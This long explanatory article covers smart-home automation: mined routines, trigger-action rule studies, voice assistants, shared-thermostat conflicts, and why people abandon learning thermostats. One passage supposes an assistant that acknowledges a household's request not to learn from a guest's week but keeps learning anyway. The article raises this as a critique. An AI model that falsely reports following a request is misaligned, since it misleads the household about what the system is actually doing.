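A household can keep its bedroom light off at 3 a.m. with a routine that lets the motion sensor turn the light on only before 11 p.m. People write many routines themselves, but software can also derive them through pattern mining, which searches a log of household activity for actions that tend to go together. A written routine is a stated preference and a mined one is a revealed preference, and either can differ from what people want.

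### Eighteen nights out of twenty

Imagine a living room with a television and a lamp that both record when they go on and off. On each of 20 consecutive evenings, somebody turned the television off, and on 18 of them the lamp went off within the next five minutes. Mining software can check how often a pattern occurs and how reliably the action follows the trigger. Here the reliability is:

nights when the lamp followed / nights when the television went off = 18 / 20 = 90%

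If the designers require at least ten occurrences and a reliability of 80%, the software creates the rule "if the television goes off, turn off the lamp".

On one of the other two nights, the woman who lives there turned the television off early to read. On the other, she went to bed and left the lamp on for her son, who was still out. The log has the same entries for both nights, with the television off and the lamp on. A motion sensor could help on the first night, because the software could wait until the room was empty before turning off the lamp. On the second night, the room would be empty and the son would still come home to a dark house.

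The software could look for something that sets the two exceptions apart from the other nights, but with only two, it might find a coincidence. Two nights picked at random from 20 consecutive ones fall on the same day of the week one time in ten. If both exceptions happened to be Tuesdays, "except on Tuesdays" would fit the log perfectly but have nothing to do with the book or the son. Every other signal in the log, such as the weather or the dishwasher, adds another chance of a coincidence.

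The 18 ordinary nights can mislead the software too. The woman turned off both the television and the lamp because she was going to bed. If she starts watching the news over breakfast in winter, the rule will turn off the lamp while she is still eating. The log also leaves out things she would like to do but can't do by hand. She may prefer the lamp to go off once she has reached the stairs, but if its only switch is on the lamp, she has to turn it off first and cross the room in the dark.

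Once the rule turns off the lamp at bedtime, she no longer has to, so the log stops showing whether she would have done it herself. The software can detect a mistake only if she turns the lamp back on.

### What people write down

If the woman wrote the rule herself, she could include the empty room and the son. Researchers call this trigger-action programming. Each rule has a trigger, an action and sometimes extra conditions, as in "if the television goes off while the room is empty, turn off the lamp". In 2014, Ur and colleagues found that people with no programming experience could quickly learn to write such rules. Later studies found that people had more trouble, especially with timing.

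Brackenbury and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, showed 153 people ready-made rules online and asked them to predict what each would do. Half the rules contained one of ten kinds of bug, which involved the order in which things ran, their timing, or people's mistaken expectations of the system. Most kinds of bug made the rules harder to predict correctly. Someone can therefore read and approve a faulty rule without realizing that it will do something they don't expect. The participants were judging other people's rules, though, and they might have been quicker to spot a fault that kept turning off their own lights.

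Many timing mistakes come from confusing events with states. An event happens at a moment, such as when rain starts, while a state lasts, such as when it is raining. A rule that closes a motorised window when rain starts acts only once. If somebody opens the window twenty minutes later to let out cooking smoke and then forgets to close it, it stays open all night. A rule that keeps the window closed whenever it is raining would prevent this, but it would also shut the window while the person was still clearing the smoke. Most people would describe either rule as "close the window if it rains".

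*Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming* (Huang and Cakmak, 2015) distinguishes three kinds of action. An action can be instantaneous, like sending a message; extended, like brewing coffee, which takes a while and then ends; or sustained, like turning on a light, which lasts until something reverses it. Someone who writes the rule "if I am in the kitchen, turn on the light" may expect the light to go off when they leave, but a system that treats it as a single command will leave the light on.

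Better wording may help. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a controlled study of 11 people with no programming experience, found that wording affected what they thought a trigger meant. But non-programmers still often confuse events with states, according to *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025).

People who write automations in code make related mistakes. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) describes users who tried to define an action by naming the state they wanted a device to be in, when the system accepted only commands. Another automation was supposed to start when an office motion sensor had detected nothing for a number of minutes that people could set on a screen. The goal was clear and reasonable, and the only mistake was using a type of trigger that could not read that number.

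Software can catch mistakes in a rule's form, but it can't detect that the user left something out of a valid rule. For example, "If the light turns on, play music" is valid even if the user meant it to apply only after 6 p.m. A rule that looks suspicious also may not be a mistake. In a survey of 447 people about tools that check rules for problems, participants did not necessarily object to the patterns the tools flagged. The share who wrote an appropriate statement of what the home should and should not do ranged from zero in some scenarios to more than 90% in others.

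A system called AutoTap lets people specify the result they want and works out the rules itself. Someone might specify that the window should never be open while the air conditioner is on. Novices made significantly fewer mistakes this way than when they wrote rules. The system can also report that two requirements conflict, for example if the same person wants the window always open. When its designers damaged ten correct programs in various ways, AutoTap made them satisfy the stated requirement again in 23 of 25 cases. But it enforces only the stated requirements, so if the damage changed a rule without breaking one, AutoTap left the changed rule alone.

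### When people don't know what to automate

To write rules, people also need to have some in mind. In *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households’ Social Needs* (Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues, 2021), families tried a programmable kit at home for six weeks. Even with a lot of help from the researchers, they had difficulty identifying anything they needed to automate, apart from social needs, which came up in every family. A family that struggles to think of rules might still recognise a good one if software proposed it.

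*Home Automation in the Wild* (Brush, Lee and colleagues, 2011) reports on visits to 14 households that already had home automation, some of them for years. The households had good and bad experiences, and the researchers identified four barriers to wider use: high cost, inflexibility, poor manageability and difficulty making the system secure. Inflexibility and poor manageability affect whether a rule keeps matching what people want. A rule that suited a couple may be wrong once they have a baby, and if changing it is hard, they may live with the wrong rule for a long time. The visits took place before most current products existed, and changing a routine in a phone app is now much easier than reprogramming many of those older systems.

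### Letting residents correct the pattern

Pattern mining could supply the missing ideas and update them as habits change, provided people can correct it. *Keeping the Resident in the Loop* (Rashidi and Cook, 2009) describes one such system, CASAS, which looked for sequences of actions that occurred often or at regular intervals, automated them, and revised the automations when the resident's behaviour changed.

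Rashidi's *Smart home adaptation based on explicit and implicit user feedback* describes an interface that let residents navigate a map of the home, look through past events and change an automation, for example by altering how long a lamp stayed on. They could also rate an automation from 1 to 5, which made the system more or less likely to use it. If they marked an activity for monitoring, the software checked it for changes and adjusted the automation to match.

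In one test, Rashidi and Cook used 62 hours of records from an apartment where two students lived. The software found that somebody often walked up to the oven, turned it to high and then ran the water. An automation that copied this pattern would turn on the oven whenever anyone walked past. A resident would see at once that the sequence was somebody cooking and reject the automation, but the software could not have learned this from the log, where walking up to the oven looked like a good trigger for turning it on.

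In a laboratory test, a volunteer spent about an hour alternating between a minute with a desk lamp on and a minute of random activity with it off. The software found the lamp pattern, but it also found patterns in the random activity, because the room was small and the volunteer accidentally repeated movements. In a second test, a volunteer turned a lamp on for one minute ten times, then began leaving it on for two minutes. The software adjusted in the right direction but estimated the new duration at 1.66 minutes, because it had also found similar patterns with other durations.

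Rashidi and Cook also replaced some of the sequences in an artificial log with random ones. The software still identified every original pattern when 12.5% of the sequences were random, and did worse beyond that. The television log, with two odd nights in 20, would fall within that limit. Software does well on a test like this by ignoring the odd sequences as errors, but in a real home they may be the evenings when the rule does the most harm. The experiments show that the software could find and follow patterns, but nobody in them lived with the resulting automations long enough to show whether people wanted them.

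### Thirty-two rules out of 1,578

Trace2TAP, a system from 2020, turns activity logs into written rules for people to choose from. For each action, such as turning on a lamp, it identifies the sensors whose readings relate to it. It then generates every rule using those sensors that would have triggered the action in at least 30% of the cases where somebody took it by hand. It groups rules that cover similar occasions, ranks them, and shows when each would have run in the past, so people can judge a rule against particular days they may remember.

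Its designers tested it in seven offices in a university computer science department from November 2019 to March 2020. Five of the offices belonged to professors and two to staff without technical expertise. For four months the occupants used their lamps and other devices by hand while the system recorded what they did. Each occupant then went through the system's suggestions in an interview, thinking aloud.

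| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Manual uses of the devices | 4,405 |
| Actions considered for automation | 18 |
| Rules proposed | 1,578 |
| Groups of similar rules | 71 |
| Rules people accepted | 32 |
| Actions those rules would automate | 16 |

People accepted only 2% of the rules, but this understates how good the suggestions were, since most were slight variations on one another. They accepted at least one rule from 31 of the 71 groups, or 44%. The typical accepted rule was second in its group's ranking, so people did not have to search far for it. Still, people rejected more than half of the groups, even though the software had derived every group from the person's own behaviour.

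The rules people accepted often matched their past behaviour poorly. On average, an accepted rule would have reproduced 57% of the occasions when the person took the action by hand, and ten rules would have reproduced less than 40%. When explaining their choices, people said that 18 of the 32 rules did what they intended. They mentioned a match with their past behaviour much less often.

One staff member often forgot to turn her lamp on, so she chose a rule that would have turned it on many times when she had not. A standard accuracy score would have counted those times as mistakes. She also used the lamp partly as a reminder to move, so she chose rules that turned it on when the sensor detected no motion. Two professors wanted their lamps on throughout working hours, whether or not they moved. One of them was happy for the lamp to come on automatically but accepted no rules for turning it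 off, because it would annoy her if it went off by mistake. Another participant rejected every rule that turned the lamp off after she had left, because she would have felt she had to go back and check.

The order of actions in the logs also depended on where the switches were. People had to turn off the light before they closed the door, but they were glad for the software to do it afterwards. More than half of the accepted rules had a trigger that sometimes came after the manual action in the log, so software that had to copy the original order would have missed many of them. In one pilot office, somebody had put a temperature sensor under the lamp. Because the lamp warmed the sensor, a rule to turn on the lamp when the temperature was high fitted the log well, and the system proposed it.

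The two staff members accepted 14 rules for 26 groups, a higher rate than the professors' 18 for 45. The staff were often willing to try a rule, while the professors, who could all program, thought harder about how it could go wrong. With only seven people, the difference could easily be chance. Still, it suggests a problem with using acceptance to measure quality, because a careful person may turn down a rule that a more trusting person would accept and later regret.

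The COVID-19 pandemic ended the study before its next phase, so these figures show what people thought of the rules in an interview, before living with them. In one of the pilot offices, a problem appeared only once a rule was in use. The occupant had chosen a suggested rule that turned the lamp off when the door had been closed for three minutes. The rule fitted the log and seemed to be what the occupant wanted, but the occupant sometimes closed the door to concentrate, and the lamp then went off. After the occupant had turned it back on several times, Trace2TAP proposed adding a condition that the sensor must detect no motion.

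### Repairing a rule after it misfires

*Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of repair in more detail. Thirty people spent 84 hours fixing rules in a simulated 3D home on their own computers. Each set of rules was nearly right. One kept a room bright but sometimes opened the shade while people were asleep.

One group of participants had to find and fix the problem in the rules by hand. A second group marked on a timeline what should or should not have happened, and the software proposed changes to the rules. For a third group, the software inferred what was wrong from the devices people had operated and the automatic actions they had reversed. People who had either kind of help could see what each proposed change would have done in the past, and they were significantly more successful at fixing the rules.

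The researchers had designed the faults, so there was always one to find. At home, someone who turns the lamp back on may want a different rule, or may just want light that evening. The timeline separates these cases better, because people mark only the occasions they consider mistakes. But it takes more effort, and few people are likely to review a timeline for a lamp that goes wrong once a month.

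### From asking to acting

Amazon put a simpler kind of pattern mining into its voice assistant, Alexa, in 2018. The feature, called Hunches, compares the state of connected devices with what is usual for the household. If somebody says good night while the living-room lamp is still on, and it is normally off by then, Alexa points this out and offers to turn it off. In 2021 Amazon added an option to let Alexa make such changes without asking.

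Turning the lamp off automatically can be less reliable than her routine suggests. On the 18 ordinary nights, the woman with the television turns the lamp off herself, so a hunch has nothing to correct. A hunch comes up only when the lamp is on at an unusual time, either because she forgot it or because she left it on deliberately. If she forgets it 30 times in a year and leaves it on for her son 10 times, turning it off automatically is right 75% of the time, however regular her other nights are. A long record of ordinary bedtimes helps the software detect that the lamp is on at an unusual time, but doesn't help it determine whether she forgot it.

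The woman knows that her son is out, so if Alexa asks before acting, she can refuse in a second. When it acts on its own, it relies on permission she may have given months earlier, when she was thinking about the nights she forgets. Automatic action is more useful when she has fallen asleep or left the house, but she is also least able to correct it then. A sensible compromise is to act without asking only when a mistake would do little harm. Turning off a lamp in an empty house is unlikely to matter, but turning off a heater in a room full of seedlings could kill them.

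### Asking in words

Older voice assistants worked best with fairly fixed commands. Amazon announced Alexa+, a version built on a large language model, in February 2025, and Google began moving its home speakers to Gemini for Home that October. Both accept loosely worded requests and can create a routine from a description. In July 2026, Wilmot (2026) reported in *Alexa+ just got a major free update* that Alexa+ had gained new smart-home capabilities and more connections to other companies' services. That October, Amazon (2026) introduced five home devices that run the latest Alexa.

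Language models should prevent many mistakes in how people write automations. The person who wrote the office automation could describe the delay in a sentence and let the assistant find a trigger that could read the number. People no longer have to know whether a system requires a command or a state. This is an improvement because such mistakes stopped people who knew exactly what they wanted.

An assistant told to close the window if it rains must still choose between closing it once and keeping it closed. A menu made the person pick one, even if they misunderstood it, but with an assistant they may not find out there was a choice until the window closes when they want it open. The assistant could read the rule back, but repeating "I'll close the window if it rains" wouldn't show whether it and the person mean the same rule.

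Vague requests leave the assistant more to guess. Suppose someone asks it to make the living room cosy, and the room has three lamps that can each be off, dim or bright. The assistant can also raise the heating or leave it alone, and it can end the arrangement at bedtime or keep it until someone cancels. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 possible responses. "Cosy" rules out a few, such as three bright lamps, but leaves dozens. *Amazon unveils Alexa Home Map* (Mangalam, 2026) describes a 3D Home Map that lets people control their devices from a model of the home. The map could make it clearer which lamp somebody means, but it would not show how dim they want it or for how long.

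An assistant can use past behaviour to fill in what a worded request leaves out, as AdaHome does by storing the actions that people confirm or correct. This brings back the problems of pattern mining. If a person chose dim light the last five times because they were watching films, the assistant may respond to their next request by dimming the lamps, even if they now want to play cards.

Benchmarks and simulations can test whether a model picks devices that exist, produces a valid rule and follows a clear instruction. For a vague request, such as making a room cosy, somebody has to decide in advance which responses are correct. A model that scores well has matched that person's idea of cosy, or the preferences of an invented resident, which a real household may not share. A field study could measure how often people reverse the assistant's actions, and ask them about the actions they left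 in place.

Being able to ask in words has therefore probably prevented some mistakes. It helps most when people know what they want but have trouble expressing it through menus or code, and less when they leave something out, because the assistant then has to notice the gap or guess. Some mistakes that used to be in rules people could read may now be in the assistant's interpretation, which they never see.

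People can also tell an assistant things that no thermostat or motion sensor could detect, such as why the Californian family turned their Nest down. A household could now say that a guest is staying until Thursday and that the assistant should not learn from this week. This works only if someone thinks to mention it and the software stores the end date and keeps those evenings out of its records. An assistant that acknowledged the request but kept learning would be worse than a thermostat that can't reply, because the family would believe their request had been followed.

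Assistants could also borrow from Trace2TAP and show people, before they turn on a new routine, what it would have done on recent evenings. For the television rule, the woman would see that the lamp would have gone out at ten past nine on the night she was reading, and again on the night her son was out. She could then ask for the lamp to stay on whenever someone was in the room or had yet to come home.

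## Homes where several people share the controls

The woman and her son want different things from the same lamp, but its log doesn't identify either of them. Thermostat logs similarly record that the setpoint changed, but rarely who changed it or for whom. Because of this attribution problem, software can easily mistake two people who disagree for one person whose wishes vary.

### Taking turns at the dial

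Suppose Ian likes 68°F and Helen likes 74°F, and they agree to take turns choosing the evening temperature. The thermostat would record 68, 74, 68, 74. One person who exercised every other evening could produce the same record. A weekly schedule also can't store the couple's arrangement, because a week has seven evenings, so Monday is Ian's turn one week and Helen's the next.

The average of their choices is 71°F. If each of them is comfortable only within 2°F of their favourite temperature, 71°F leaves both uncomfortable every evening, whereas taking turns left each of them comfortable half the time. The simple learner described earlier, which moves its setpoint a fraction *a* of the way towards each new choice, does no better. Once it has settled into a pattern, the person whose turn it is finds the setpoint wrong by:

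gap = 6 / (2 − *a*) degrees Fahrenheit

If *a* is 1, the learner copies the latest choice and is wrong by 6°F every time, because it offers Ian's temperature on Helen's evenings and vice versa. If *a* is 0.5, the error is 4°F. The error falls towards 3°F as *a* approaches zero, but the software then hardly adjusts to new choices.

When two people adjust the thermostat on the same evening, a learner that favours the most recent input follows whoever acted last. Under the Nest patent's method, if Ian sets 68°F at 7 p.m. and Helen changes it to 74°F twenty minutes later, the new schedule calls for 74°F at 7 p.m. That makes sense for one person who changed their mind, but here it combines Ian's time with Helen's temperature. A researcher counting overrides would count two, although Helen was correcting Ian's setting and not the thermostat's.

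Whether any temperature would suit both Ian and Helen depends on how flexible they are. *KRATOS* (2019), which describes an access-control system for shared smart homes, calls a disagreement a hard conflict if people's demands do not overlap and a soft conflict if they do. Ian accepts 66–70°F and Helen 72–76°F, so their conflict is hard. If Ian accepted 64–72°F and Helen 70–78°F, it would be soft, and anything from 70°F to 72°F would suit both. Their log might look the same in both cases, because people often choose their favourite temperature even when they would accept another.

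### The person with the app

Now suppose that only Ian has the app and he makes nine of every ten changes. The average chosen temperature is then 68.6°F. The software may label this average the household's preference, but it depends mostly on who has the app.

One of the Nest owners Yang and Newman interviewed, a professor in Colorado, kept a manual schedule so that the Nest would follow his choices rather than learn from his family. He believed that they set the temperature unnecessarily high or low and often forgot to change it before going out. A log could support his complaint about forgetting. But whether a temperature is unnecessarily high depends partly on how cold the other person feels, and the researchers heard only his side.

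*You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of how families manage energy, describes how a smart home can make one person's preference look like a household decision and last as long as one. It also found that the authority to turn preferences into automated rules was gendered. The professor's relatives could presumably still turn the dial, but the thermostat would return to his schedule.

The person who installs a device often gains this sort of control without seeking it. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) studied how people share smart-home devices. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) discusses their idea of a "smart home driver" and the resulting imbalance of power. *You, Me, and IoT* (Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues, 2020) reports that Geeng and Roesner found tensions when people chose and installed devices, used them day to day, dealt with faults, and lived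 with them over the long term. Many of these tensions came from differences in "power, agency, technical skill, and technical interest".

Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021), in *We Just Use What They Give Us*, call the people who add functions to a smart home "pilots" and the people who live with the results "passengers". From an online survey and one-hour interviews, they concluded that this division is common in shared homes and affects the habits people form around devices. The interviews suggested that smart homes reflect the pilots' values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their lives. Pilots do try to accommodate passengers, but they put their own needs first, according to the account of the same research by Pattnaik, Li and Nurse (2024) in *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments*.

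App design can widen the gap between the person who sets up the devices and the others in the home. *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 people with at least four smart devices and interviewed eight of them. One said their wife could not change routines they added in the app for their Tapo devices. The same person could see the thermostat's history in the Nest app but not in Google Home, so someone who uses only Google Home has less chance of working out why the house is cold. Sometimes the person who controls the devices lives elsewhere. Participants in *Strangers in the Room* (2020) worried about the power that landlords could have as administrators of their tenants' devices.

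Such arrangements don't always cause resentment. Some of the 508 people in Apthorpe and colleagues' survey said connected devices made their household easier to run. Only a few described conflicts over thermostats, usually between partners. One wrote, "My wife and I often disagree on how to program our Nest thermostat."

### Two weeks of thermostat discussions in Ohio

For *Thermostat wars?* (Sintov, White and Walpole, 2019), research assistants went door to door in Columbus, Ohio, in autumn 2017 to find people who lived with others in a home with an adjustable thermostat. The analysis covers one person from each of 112 households. Every night for two weeks, the researchers asked these people whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat and what the household had said about the temperature. Thermostat logs don't record those conversations. The researchers received 1,413 of a possible 1,568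 replies.

The households discussed the temperature on 243 of those days. The researchers classed a discussion as an agreement if people agreed throughout (55 days), a compromise if they disagreed at first but agreed by the end (58 days), and a conflict if they were still disagreeing at the end (31 days). The other replies were too vague to classify.

Thermostat adjustments were more common on days with agreements and less common on days with conflicts, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Among days with similar reports of discomfort, the odds of an adjustment were more than twice as high if people had agreed or compromised, and about three-quarters lower if there had been a conflict. The size of that reduction is uncertain because there were so few conflicts, and the published margin of error runs from about 30% to 90%.

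Software that treats an hour without a button press as evidence of comfort can be wrong when people share a thermostat. If Helen says she is cold, Ian disagrees and nobody touches the dial, the software will treat the evening as evidence that the current temperature is comfortable. If they compromise on 71°F, it will record a setpoint that neither would have chosen alone.

Women reported being uncomfortable on an average of 0.77 days over the two weeks, compared with 0.21 for men. Both figures are probably too low, because the nightly questions did not ask directly about comfort. Women also expressed a stronger preference for warmth. They were less likely than men to report agreements and compromises, and slightly more likely to report conflicts, although this last difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

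Sintov and colleagues suggest that people may give in to men more often, but they had only one account from each home, after early attempts to recruit pairs failed. A husband might have called a conversation a compromise when his wife would have called it a conflict. The sample was also unusually well off, with 79% of households earning more than $100,000, and it was often unclear from the diaries whether an adjustment was up or down.

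Sintov and colleagues also cite earlier research in which women were uncomfortable at home more often than men but adjusted the thermostat less often. In such homes, a thermostat that learns from adjustments gives less weight to the people who are uncomfortable more often.

### The residents nobody interviewed

Sintov and colleagues point out that most research on household energy use relies on one person's account. Studies of learning thermostats have mainly interviewed the person who bought the device, who is probably also the one whose choices it learned. Yang and Newman spoke only to the main user in 15 of their 19 households. Main users also wrote all the diaries.

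Yang and Newman interviewed four residents besides the main users, too few to show how such residents felt in general. They list one among the people who thought the learning worked well enough and one among those who did not, and each agreed with the main user of the same thermostat. They put the other two in neither group. One of these was the woman who used to wear a sweatshirt indoors in summer, which the researchers learned because they interviewed her as well as the main user.

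Shared control affects how we should read other results. When a ThermoCoach household accepted a suggested schedule, for instance, one person may have made the choice alone, as in the case of the man whose wife came back to a house that was too warm.

### Giving each person a profile

Separate profiles let software record which account each change came from. If the thermostat can also detect who is at home, it can use 74°F when Helen is alone and 68°F when Ian is. That would resolve much of their disagreement if they are usually home at different times.

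When both are at home, somebody still has to decide how much each person's preference counts:

| How to combine the two preferences | Setpoint | Reason for doing it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Count both people equally | 71°F | Neither person's comfort matters more |
| Count Helen twice | 72°F | Being away from her ideal bothers her twice as much |
| Count Ian twice | 70°F | He pays two-thirds of the bill |
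| Count each person's changes | 68.6°F | People who change the setting more often may care more |

Profiles can supply the numbers for the last row. That row is the hardest to defend, since Ian makes most of the changes because he has the app. Profiles can't show which reason is fair. Even for the second row, somebody has to compare how much two people suffer, and Helen has a motive to exaggerate.

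A profile also identifies only the person who made a change. If Helen turns the heat up to 78°F for a feverish child, the software will record 78°F as her own preference. The child has no profile, and neither did the California man's pregnant daughter when she came to stay. A dial on the wall usually can't identify who is turning it. Many other devices have also failed to distinguish between users. *Strangers in the Room* mentions smart TVs with this problem and Alexa speakers that kept a single log of everyone's requests.

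Most practical experience with separate accounts concerns what people are allowed to do, not what a device learns about them. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, tested a multi-user design in people's homes. They noted that Samsung's SmartThings offered only full administrator accounts, so an installer could not give a relative limited control. According to Apthorpe and colleagues' summary of the findings, people wanted to restrict who could change a device's configuration, but trust, respect and convenience discouraged them from using such controls. Families might neglect thermostat profiles for the same reasons.

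Identifying people can also do harm, because a log that names who made each change shows who was at home and who turned up the heat. Pattnaik and colleagues mention the use of temperature control in abusive relationships, where such a log could give an abuser another way to monitor a partner. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a long-term study of smart homes, recommends avoiding unnecessary inferences about residents and giving the less powerful ones shared controls and a way to object. A visible note that Ian set the current schedule, with a button for Helen to propose a change, would partly meet that aim without recording everyone's movements.

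### Heating room by room

Room sensors show where people are and how warm it is there. If each room has its own heating control, as in the British PreHeat homes, Helen can have 74°F in the study while Ian has 68°F in the living room, so both can be comfortable as long as they are in different rooms.

With one furnace and one thermostat for the whole house, sensors can only change which room's temperature the thermostat follows. Suppose the study is always 4°F colder than the living room. Heating the study to Helen's 74°F would bring the living room to 78°F, 10°F warmer than Ian likes. If the thermostat followed the average of the two rooms, the living room would be cooler, but the study would be too cold for Helen. More accurate readings would show this conflict more clearly but wouldn't resolve it.

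Sensors also can't help when people with incompatible preferences share a room. *A Conflict Detection Framework for IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2020) gives an invented example in which one resident likes the living room at 20–22°C and another at 25–27°C. The midpoint, 23.5°C, is too warm for one and too cool for the other. One of them could move to another room, but the temperature the software sets would determine who has to leave. *A Survey on Conflict Detection in IoT-based Smart Homes* (2023) argues that resolving such conflicts has received too little attention, and that people with strict preferences need a different approach from flexible ones.

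### Putting the temperature to a vote

Offices have more people to satisfy, so some systems collect votes. Voting can include people who would never touch a shared thermostat, although it still misses anyone who doesn't vote. The warmer and cooler buttons in the Sydney office were a simple voting system. Sintov and colleagues mention systems that would let each person enter a preferred temperature and then negotiate between those preferences, but the real-world demonstrations they cite had fewer than ten participants.

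The rule for combining votes affects both the temperature chosen and whether people vote honestly. Suppose three colleagues want 68°F, 70°F and 75°F. If the system uses the average, it chooses 71°F. The third person can raise that to 74°F by asking for 84°F, so the votes soon reflect tactics more than comfort. If the system uses the middle vote, it chooses 70°F, and asking for 84°F changes nothing. That rule doesn't work for a couple, because two votes have no single middle one.

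With anonymous buttons, ten presses by one impatient person also look the same as one press by each of ten people. Requiring everyone to log in would fix that, but fewer people would probably vote.

Even an honest count of votes can leave the same minority uncomfortable every day. If four people in an office want 68°F and two want 74°F, the median vote is 68°F and the two are always cold. The system could instead set 74°F on one day in three, in proportion to their numbers. That would share the discomfort more evenly, but on those days four people would be uncomfortable instead of two, and the votes can't show whether the group would consider that fair.

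## Trust, and why people switch the learning off

An office worker who is outvoted on the temperature every day may stop voting, and people at home give up on automation too. Some owners take a learning thermostat off the wall. Others keep it but turn off the learning, or leave the learning on and stop checking what it does. Owners can also lose features they still want when the manufacturer ends support. All of these can count as abandonment, but only some suggest that the device misjudged what people wanted.

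### How often people give up

Most of the evidence comes from small studies of the Nest. Yang and Newman report that one of their 19 households had abandoned the thermostat by the end of their 2012 study. A year later, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi went back to nine of those households for *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (2014) and interviewed 15 people, who had by then lived with the Nest for 12 to 21 months.

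| What happened | Device and date | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The owner removed the device | Nest, US, 2012 | 1 of 19 households |
| The household turned off an automatic feature | ecobee's price-response feature, Ontario, 2019–20 | 7% after enrolling |
| People kept the device but stopped checking it | Nest, US, 2013 | Most of 15 people; only 2 said they still paid attention to it to save energy |
| The manufacturer ended support | First- and second-generation Nest, 2025 | All owners lost the app |

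These figures are rough. The early adopters in Yang and Newman's study may have been slower than most people to remove a thermostat they had chosen. Owners who had lost interest may also have been less willing to give a second interview. The Ontario feature did not learn preferences, so its 7% is only a loose guide to how many people would turn off learning. Neither Nest study counts the owners who turned off Auto-Schedule. The rate probably depends heavily on the device, since people switched off their automatic blinds in most of the Dutch offices.

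Abandonment was much more common in Koehler, Lazar and colleagues' *Why We Use and Abandon Smart Devices* (2015). The researchers let 17 people, recruited at a technology company, spend up to $1,000 each on smart devices that might help them reach a personal goal. Most bought wearables such as activity trackers and posture sensors. About two months later, the participants were using only 10 of 49 devices as intended on at least four days a week. They used another five for ordinary purposes such as telling the time, had stopped using 33, and had not received the last one.

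People gave up on wearable trackers because they had no use for the data, because they thought the devices were meant for someone else, such as athletes, or because of the upkeep. A tracker needs charging, and its owner has to remember to put it on. Several people stopped for good after a holiday or a flat battery broke the habit. A thermostat needs no such effort, and a house can't easily do without one, so removing it usually means installing another. A disappointed thermostat owner is therefore more likely to keep the device and use only its basic functions.

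### Not knowing what to correct

People can't easily correct a device if they don't know why it did something. Suppose a man finds his house too warm at 6 p.m. every Wednesday. The thermostat may have learned a setpoint from him, its motion sensor may have detected the dog, or his wife may have changed the schedule in the app. Each cause needs a different fix, and he has to wait a week to see whether a fix worked. If the three causes are equally likely, he will make one wrong change on average before he finds the right one.

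A user who changes the wrong setting can also break something that was working. If he turns off occupancy sensing, for example, the thermostat may heat the house while he is out. After two failures, he could easily conclude that nobody can correct the thermostat, and turn off its learning. One of Yang and Newman's diarists thought the Nest's short instructions made this problem more likely because they required trust "perhaps before trust is earned".

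In *Living with an autonomous spatiotemporal home heating system*, Kruusimägi, Sharples and Robinson (2017) describe testing their occupancy software in three Nottingham flats. They told residents very little about how the software decided when to heat each room. Two residents, whom the study calls Diane and Paul, once came home to find all their heaters on. They had been using the app as a remote switch, so they attributed the automatic heating to chance or a fault. Paul never used the app to warm the flat before he got home. He was not sure why, but said he may have been afraid that a heater would start a fire while nobody was there.

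Carl, who lived in another flat, understood better what the system was doing. He had often worked late in his lounge, and after he gave up the habit, the heating still came on there at about two in the morning. He realised the system was following his old routine, which sometimes made him more forgiving, although the heating still annoyed him.

The residents rated their control over the heating at 4.3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and slightly higher during automatically planned heating than at other times, which suggests that automation did not in itself make them feel powerless. In interviews, they mostly complained about times when the heating did something unexpected. The ratings are hard to interpret, though. Carl admitted giving some low scores out of habit, and a woman whose flat rarely needed heating said she did not really have control because she wasn't doing anything.

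### Explaining a little at a time

Yang and Newman proposed a remedy they call incidental intelligibility, in which the device gives small explanations while people are using it for something else. They reasoned that few people want to study their thermostat and that most become curious only after something goes wrong. For instance, when somebody turns the dial to 68°F on a Tuesday evening, the screen could show that the thermostat will now use 68°F every weekday evening. The person would learn how the software generalises and could correct it before Wednesday evening.

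The Nottingham trial included a small test of whether showing residents a forecast helped them understand the automation. In two of the flats, the app had a graph of each room's temperature over the past two hours, with a forecast for the next two. In the third, it showed only the current temperature. The researchers expected the residents with the graph to explain the automation better, but there was little difference. This is weak evidence against explanations, because there were only three households and the app didn't make clear that the forecast reflected the system's own heating plans. At first, residents learned more from hearing the heaters' plugs switch on than from the app.

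Residents in the trial also ignored most messages about their heating. The system sent 3,059 notifications, almost seven per household per day, and residents opened 1.8% of them. Some notifications asked how warm people felt. Others asked whether the heating should be on in a room where the system had not expected anyone, and these got only 38 responses. Yet residents submitted more than 400 comfort ratings, nearly all just after they had changed the temperature, when the app took them to the rating screen. This supports Yang and Newman's view that the best time to involve people is when they are already adjusting the heating, though it doesn't show that they would understand an explanation at that moment.

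Explanations can also reveal too much. When Diane got a notification at work at 10:30 a.m., she knew that Paul had only just got up. In a shared home, the heating often comes on because a particular person was in a particular room, so explaining why it came on can reveal where that person was.

The British trial of price-based learning and the experiments with a display for automatic blinds, both described earlier, are more encouraging. In both, people seemed to benefit from seeing immediately what the system was doing. The current Nest's learning message is a step in this direction, but owners also need to know which days a change will affect.

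A good way to test such messages would be to ask owners what they expect the thermostat to do next Tuesday, then compare their answers with its schedule. Asking whether they trust it would not be enough, because people can trust a device for poor reasons. One man in the Nest follow-up, who had not checked his schedule for about a year, said "I just have faith in it," explaining that the thermostat was computerised and fancy and lit up when he put his hand near it.

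### When satisfied owners stop looking

New Nest owners paid much more attention to their thermostats than people with ordinary ones did. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi compared them with 16 people, half with manual thermostats and half with programmable ones, who had kept diaries about their thermostats for three weeks in autumn 2011. One man in the diary group often waited up to two hours for his house to cool because he had never bothered to learn what the program button did. Others in that group set a schedule at the start of the season and left it alone. Many of the Nest owners kept reviewing and editing their schedules. One noticed that his air conditioning was running for ten or more hours a day, raised the setpoint by 1°F, and saw the running time fall to six or seven hours, though cooler weather could have contributed.

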